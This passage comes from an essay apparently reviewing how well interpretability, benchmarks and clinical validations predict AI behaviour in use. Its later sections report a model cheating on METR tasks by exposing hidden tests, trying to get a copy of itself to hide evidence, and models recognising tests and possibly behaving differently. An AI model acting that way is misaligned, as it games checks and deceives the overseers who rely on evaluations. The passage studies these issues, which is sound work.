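Li and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. They replaced the attention in each bracket model with equal weights for all earlier positions, which erases any hierarchical pattern. If the heads carried out the rule, models that had them should follow it less after this change.

This happened for one type of head, which always attends more to the positions that break the rule. Another type switches between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ends, and models with this type rejected more of the new strings once their attention was removed. The pattern was associated with the nesting rule across models but worked against it within each model. Removing the heads changed almost nothing in the question models.

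An appendix to the study qualifies this finding. The researchers had used behaviour on the new strings to classify the heads that worked against the rule. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, removing attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. About a quarter of the switching heads changed their behaviour on the new strings, so the two classifications pick out different sets of heads. The study therefore shows that a sign can forecast a rule while working against it, but not that signs found on familiar data usually do this.

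For realists, the result leaves open the possibility that nested structure might predict the network's behaviour without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Li and colleagues describe their stance as instrumentalist. They treat nested structure as part of their scientific model of the network, which is good enough if it predicts well, whatever the network really does.

The table gives some support to this stance. A random forest using general statistics of attention, such as the size of the largest weight, forecast slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, even though those statistics have nothing to do with nesting. Understanding what a head tracks gave the researchers a reason to look at that head and a hypothesis they could check, but it did not make the forecast more accurate.

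In the bracket models, the training process tends to produce the heads and the rule together, so the heads are a good guide to the rule only while that process stays the same. The forecasts got worse when the training settings changed, as we would expect of a sign that does not cause what it forecasts. Because the link is only a correlation, the method is also hard to use on a single large model. Li and colleagues could establish the correlation because they had 180 models whose behaviour on the new strings they already knew. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real models, and that researchers rarely know the candidate rules in advance. Researchers who do know them can test a model directly on a string such as ")(" without examining its heads.

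### Checking whether a language model still uses the same method

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue for predicting a model's behaviour from its causal mechanisms. They used a two-stage method to test whether they could tell from the internal workings of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, which of its answers were correct after the input distribution shifted.

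In the first stage, the researchers describe how the model solves a task on familiar inputs by identifying a few intermediate facts it has to work out, and they find which of its internal values carry each fact. For example, to answer whether an item costs between $5 and $9, the model has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. To find the values that carry the second fact, the researchers copy part of the internal values from one question into another and check that the answer changes as it should. If they copy the values for "not below the upper limit" into a question whose answer was yes, the answer should change to no.

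In the second stage, which Huang and colleagues call counterfactual simulation, the researchers use the same copying on an unfamiliar input, such as the question in Turkish lira. Suppose the item costs 12 lira, the limits are 5 and 9, and the model says no. They copy the relevant internal values into several dollar questions that the model answers correctly. If the answers change to no, the model has worked out the fact in its usual way, and its answer about lira is probably right. If they don't, the model has probably stopped using the method that made it reliable.

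They tried it on five tasks:

- PriceTag, the price question above;
- indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "Ana and Tom were at work, and Tom handed the keys to" with the right name;
- RAVEL, which tests the recall of facts;
- MMLU, the multiple-choice questions on academic subjects;
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction.

They knew the model's method well for the first two tasks and only partly for the other three.

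The main alternatives were the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own output) and linear probes that predict correctness from internal values chosen without regard to their causal role. The table shows some of the results under shift, again as areas under the curve. For the alternatives, it shows whichever version did best.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Non-causal probe | Counterfactual simulation |
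|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, other currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, other language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Facts, other worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Instructions, greater length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such tests, and its average area under the curve was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where the researchers understood the task best. On familiar multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better than simulation (0.81 against 0.79), which Huang and colleagues attribute to the mixture of subjects. Questions on law and algebra share little besides their format, so researchers have at best a very incomplete account of how the model answers them.

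Huang and colleagues' result is the best evidence for explanation in this part of the literature, because a causal account found on familiar data remained useful after a shift that made simpler signals unreliable. However, they tested only changes that leave the task itself the same, and they chose ones that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. Their method also needs the new input, because it checks each answer as the model gives it, whereas Li and colleagues forecast a whole rule in advance. It takes the model's own answer as its reference, so it is likely to miss cases where the model cleanly works out the wrong fact and answers accordingly.

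Not every true causal account is useful for prediction. Some internal values early in the model's processing strongly affect the answer but hardly predict whether it is right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its answer is right, and that its errors arise later.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether causes matter because they compare different things. Li and colleagues compare many models, and training can make a harmless or even harmful pattern occur together with a rule across those models. Huang and colleagues compare many inputs to one model, where there is less reason to expect a value that plays no part in producing the answer to keep tracking whether the answer is right. Their setting is the one that applies to someone relying on a single model.

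### Accounts that stop matching the model

An explanation of a network is usually a simplification, and one that matches the network well on familiar data may match it less well on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on balanced brackets and on completing computer code. They then replaced the networks' internal values with simpler versions, for example by grouping similar values and treating each group as one value. The simplified models matched the originals closely on familiar data but less closely on systematically new cases.

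Sometimes the original network handled new inputs that its simplified version did not, so a person relying on the simplified version would have been too pessimistic about the network. In other cases the simplified version did better, which is more dangerous because it would make the network seem more reliable than it is.

The modular-addition network shows a harmless form of this. When Nanda and colleagues replaced its scores with the pure sum of cosines, its test loss, a measure of error, fell to about a fifth, so the formula is slightly more accurate than the network it describes. Because there are only 12,769 possible pairs, they could check that the difference didn't matter.

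Probes can fail in the same way. A probe on the last word of the prompt predicted right answers to the dollar-price questions with an area under the curve of 0.955, but this fell to 0.63 when Huang and colleagues changed the currency. On the task of naming the right person, rewording the sentences lowered it from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Probes on the values with a causal role also lost accuracy, though usually less. A probe's accuracy, like that of ADeLe's predictors, is therefore established only for the kind of inputs it was tested on.

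Automatically discovered features can also fail on new inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that these lists depend on the text used to build them. One feature that researchers found in chat conversations seemed to control whether a model refuses a request, but it did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Other studies found that features which help to detect accidental correlations in simple settings often fail on out-of-distribution data, and that adjusting a feature to steer a model works on some inputs but not others.

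Lee and colleagues give an example of why familiar data can't settle what a feature means. Suppose that in some training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A value inside a translation model that becomes large for those sentences might stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model has a bias about professions if the value stands for "doctor" and the model uses it to choose masculine words, but not if the value stands for "male". Only sentences that separate the two, such as one about a female doctor, can show which it is. Shortcuts cause the same difficulty for benchmarks.

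### Judging interpretability by what it predicts

Lee and colleagues nevertheless argue that interpretability could become a form of evaluation in its own right. They think developers could learn by inspecting a model why it fails, whether it reached a right answer through faulty reasoning, and which inputs are likely to cause trouble. They require that a claim about a model's workings be falsifiable, be reproducible across repeated analyses and small changes, and predict behaviour that the researchers have not yet observed.

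They rate four families of methods against these conditions, and none meets all three. They rate attention patterns as failing every condition, which looks too harsh on the last one. Attention patterns did predict how bracket models would treat new strings, although those were small models built for the purpose. At least one failure has also been successfully predicted from a model's internal workings. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee and co-workers inspected attention patterns in a language model performing a counting task, used them to propose a specific way the model could go wrong, and constructed an illusion to test it.

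Some leading researchers have lowered their ambitions. Nanda, who led the modular-addition work, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In July 2025 Wiblin interviewed him and described his move away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. Late that year his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work that people can check against measurable results. It recommends using proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and adding complicated ones only after those have failed.

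In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on work at Anthropic on whether a model can tell that someone is testing it. In that work, a simple adjustment of the model's internal values worked better than more elaborate methods.

This is an instrumentalist standard applied to explanations instead of models. It leaves open whether a method that does best on a proxy task will work on the real goal, but it does protect researchers from appealing explanations that nobody can use. Researchers found most of the failures described above by comparing an explanation of a model with the model's behaviour on new inputs.

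A competition now makes that comparison for harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives entrants an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as renamed variables, typing errors or irrelevant information. The entrant's system must predict whether the model will still answer most of the altered versions correctly. The organisers' mathematicians write each solution as a short program so that they can generate any number of versions with known answers. Half of the 180 problems are unpublished, and the organisers plan to include at least eight models.

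The paper shows that strong models can be fragile. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% when the organisers rephrased the question. On another, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 30% when they introduced typing errors. These are selected examples, and every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per version. With so few attempts, Gemini's fall from six successes to three could easily be due to chance.

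Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on one model of about 8 billion parameters, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's internal values was right in 58% of cases, with a margin of error of about 8 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A method based on how confident the model was while reasoning did better this time, at 69%, with a margin of about 10 points. Neither method uses a causal account of how the model solves the problem. Huang and colleagues had such an account for prices and names, but nobody has one for olympiad mathematics.

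Entrants to the AIMO Interpretability Challenge may use a model's weights, its internal values, its output probabilities or any other statistic of its behaviour. A system that ignores the model's internal workings could therefore win, so the competition is a fair test of whether using them helps. According to the challenge's website, entries close on 25 October 2026 and the workshop on the results is on 11 December.

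## Test results compared with what happened in use

Hospitals, members of the public and software developers already use systems that nobody can fully explain. For a few of these systems, researchers have compared performance in use with earlier test results.

### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released an alarm that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built and tested it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

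Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, so it missed two-thirds of them, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

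The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined success. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the alarm's inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 9:00, the score jumps at 9:15, and the patient meets the clinical definition at noon. A test that counts the jump as an early warning credits the alarm for detecting what the doctor already suspected. Wong, Otles and their colleagues used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

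The model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, but Epic kept its details private. Anyone reading its weights could have seen that it relied on antibiotic orders, but not how Epic had decided who had sepsis and when, which mattered at least as much. As with Sullivan's three networks, the useful knowledge was about how the data related to the illness.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records before switching it on. Epic told researchers in a meeting that the area under the curve was 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, starting as soon as each system adopted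 it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, per hospital stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The same for single scores, looking four hours ahead | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

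In this case the developer's test results carried over. Each hospital's figure for whole stays was close to Epic's range or above it. The original version, which the researchers ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also remained accurate, with areas under the curve of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. That check addresses the main complaint about the original version.

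The other results in the table carried over less well. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 37 at Emory but 14 at Michigan, so Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% if it used Emory's. MetroHealth had the best area under the curve, but Oregon's alerts were right more often because sepsis was more than three times as common there. For each case found over the next 12 hours, staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

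All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own records, so the study doesn't show how the unadjusted model would have performed in new settings. The success is evidence for testing and adjusting models locally, which an instrumentalist would recommend anyway. It can't show which change was responsible, because Epic replaced the type of model, addressed the earlier criticisms of method and allowed local adjustment all at once.

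The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The clinical definition the researchers used counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Treatment could therefore make a false warning look right, whereas in the asthma case it could make a correct warning look wrong. Wong, Currey and their colleagues think the effect was small, since sepsis was no more common than before and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

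### How typical the failures are

The first version was also checked outside Epic in places other than Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results across such outside checks ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. A reader who knew only the best result would have concluded that Epic's figures were accurate.

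Researchers also choose which models to check and which results to publish. Suppose 10 of 100 hospital models fail in use, and researchers publish studies of five failures and five successes. Half the published studies would report a failure, although only one model in ten failed. The published record probably overrepresents failures, because a failure in a product that hundreds of hospitals use is more striking than a success.

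There is also a bias in the other direction, because many failures go unnoticed. Wong, Currey and their colleagues point out that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The published cases show that a model can pass its developer's test and do badly in use, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how likely that is for the next model it buys.

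### Chatbots that knew the answer

The sepsis alarm reads records that exist anyway, but a chatbot depends on what its user types. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford tested the effect of this dependence in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that 1,298 people in Britain had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing their doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual sources.

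When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a correct condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming the condition. The control group, which used other sources, mostly search engines, named a correct condition more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

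Information went missing at three points, which University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) sets out.

The first loss of accuracy came before the model answered, because participants often described things incompletely or wrongly and tended to give details a few at a time. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Doctors learn to ask for missing details, and much of a diagnosis comes from doing so. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one in 66 cases.

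The model could also answer badly, or answer differently after a small change in wording. Two participants described the bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get help at once. The other had a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could kill the patient. Mahdi says that nobody knows why the change in wording mattered so much. Part of the reason may be that a sudden headache that is the worst of someone's life is a recognised warning sign of this kind of bleed, and the second description left out both facts, which a doctor would have asked about.

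Finally, users missed some of the correct information the chatbots gave them. A family doctor who co-wrote the study writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition somewhere in the conversation, but participants didn't always notice it or remember it when they gave their answer. The replies also mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

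The final score doesn't distinguish between these losses. A result of 35% could come from a model that names the right condition in 70% of conversations, if half of its users pass it on, or from a model that names it in only 35%, if users always pass it on. The first problem calls for clearer answers and the second for better questions. The researchers had to read conversations to tell them apart, and they examined about 30 in detail, which is enough to identify the kinds of loss but not to measure how large each one is.

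The models' test results were accurate for cases where the model received a complete description written by a doctor. It would be a mistake to use the 94.9% figure to predict how the models perform when patients use them. Knowing more about the models' internal workings would not have corrected this mistake, because two of the three losses happened partly or wholly outside the models. Trying the system with people did correct it, and an instrumentalist can count that as a success for testing, provided the test includes the user.

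Participants were acting out scenarios, though, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or read the reply more closely. The researchers also ran the study in late 2024, with models that were state of the art at the time. According to the Gavi article, studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes one such study, of ChatGPT Health. The system advised evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that called for an emergency department. When friends or family played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide margin of error (3.7 to 36.6). If one recommendation in ten would otherwise have shifted, a ratio of 11.7 would raise the share to 57%. The study measured the system's advice and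 not what people did with it, so it supports the worry about newer systems but does not replicate the Oxford result.

### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

An AI agent can also pass a test in ways that the test's designers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, publishes a widely quoted measure called the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to complete more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by the time people needed, at which that chance is 50%.

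In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models whose ARC-AGI-3 results depended on the harness. On METR's standard set-up, it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

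| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. To see why how we count cheating has such an effect, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It succeeds honestly six times, cheats eight times and fails six times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same record therefore gives a time horizon shorter than eight hours, exactly eight hours, or longer.

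Each rule measures something different. Someone who wants to delegate work should count cheating as failure, because the work didn't get done, but that count is weak evidence of what the model could have done if it had found no loophole. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts overstate its ability. Leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can get a test to report a pass.

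METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. The time horizon could not be interpreted without knowing how the model had obtained its passes. To find out, METR searches the records of each attempt with language models and keywords, and people then review the suspicious ones. This gives a modest explanation, since it covers what the model did but not how its internal values produced that behavior.

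Unintended solutions don't always change the results much. When Anthropic improved its detection of them on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it found three more in the best single-agent result for Claude Opus 4.6. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version, it found 11. It removed the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right. Rerunning the problems is the better method where possible, because it tests what the model can do without the loophole.

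Estimates of time horizons also change for reasons other than cheating. METR (2026) re-measured older models in January with new tasks and software. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Even a stable estimate is easy to misread as a 50% chance of success on every task of about that length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

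### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A test result can also overstate how useful a model's work is, even when the model didn't cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model writes a change to the code, and an automatic program tests whether it works. In METR (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. Nearly all the changes had passed the automatic tests, and the reviewers didn't know whether an AI or a person had written them.

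To account for disagreement among reviewers, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects.

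Reviewers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring a project's standards. They rejected others for breaking other code or for not solving the problem that the tests were supposed to check. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but reviewers also found more basic failures among its passing changes. The step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality.

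METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't do better, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak, and it disappears if the analysis includes only the best model at each date. The models are also old now.

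Automatic tests can also reject solutions that work because, as OpenAI notes, programmers wrote the tests in such benchmarks to confirm one particular change. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems it checked, but it examined just 31 rejected changes. A benchmark score of 60% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of real problems a model would solve, depending on the project and on who decides that a problem is solved.

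### Models that recognise a test

The cheating and the coding study concern what counts as a pass. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects whether the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If the model responds to being tested, the test and actual use are different distributions even if every other detail matches.

Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 5% of the cases it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, 1,000 tests will produce about five harmful shortcuts, a rate of 0.5%, which is a tenth of the rate in use. Another 10,000 tests would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. Formal results on agents similarly show that past choices may not determine the next choice once conditions change.

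Developers look for evaluation awareness in two ways, and the simpler is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the report on tests that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios that gave models the chance to attempt blackmail or murder. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations of that sort (quoted in Willison 2025). Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the rate of such remarks was "significantly higher than in prior models". It also reports that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. The increase in awareness makes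 that improvement harder to interpret, because a model that recognised more of the tests might do better on them without behaving any better in use.

Counting a model's comments about being tested is a crude measure of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such comments than for Claude Opus 4.6, and attributes most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model words them. The clear cases came mainly from scenarios that were extreme or made their purpose obvious, such as one in which the model was told that a dangerous AI had stolen it. A model that calls such a scenario implausible may be right.

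The other method looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal values, where it may be present even if the model's output doesn't mention it. By this measure, Mythos Preview showed awareness that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Test scores can't replace interpretability here, because the question is whether the scores are representative. But probes are imperfect, so 29% might be too high or too low.

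A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only as far as it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic found hints of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded. It reported "only modest behavioral effects" and called these trends worth watching. Measuring the effect requires comparing a model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, and testers find it harder to create cases where the model doesn't suspect one.

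### What developers and testers conclude

Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and their documents show how they judge its risk from tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, and its tests revealed no new concerning alignment properties. The argument is reasonable if the tests would reveal such properties, but any error in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5, and a model that recognised the tests might not show such properties even if it had them.

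GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and OpenAI's own monitoring had caught it trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, arguing that because the bad behaviour was easy to see, OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also credited OpenAI for monitoring how staff used the model inside the company and for not training it on its written reasoning, which could have taught it to conceal its intentions.

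The same reasoning makes a clean result ambiguous. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle the question, since doing so "requires deep access to internal systems", and METR had less access than that. It also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
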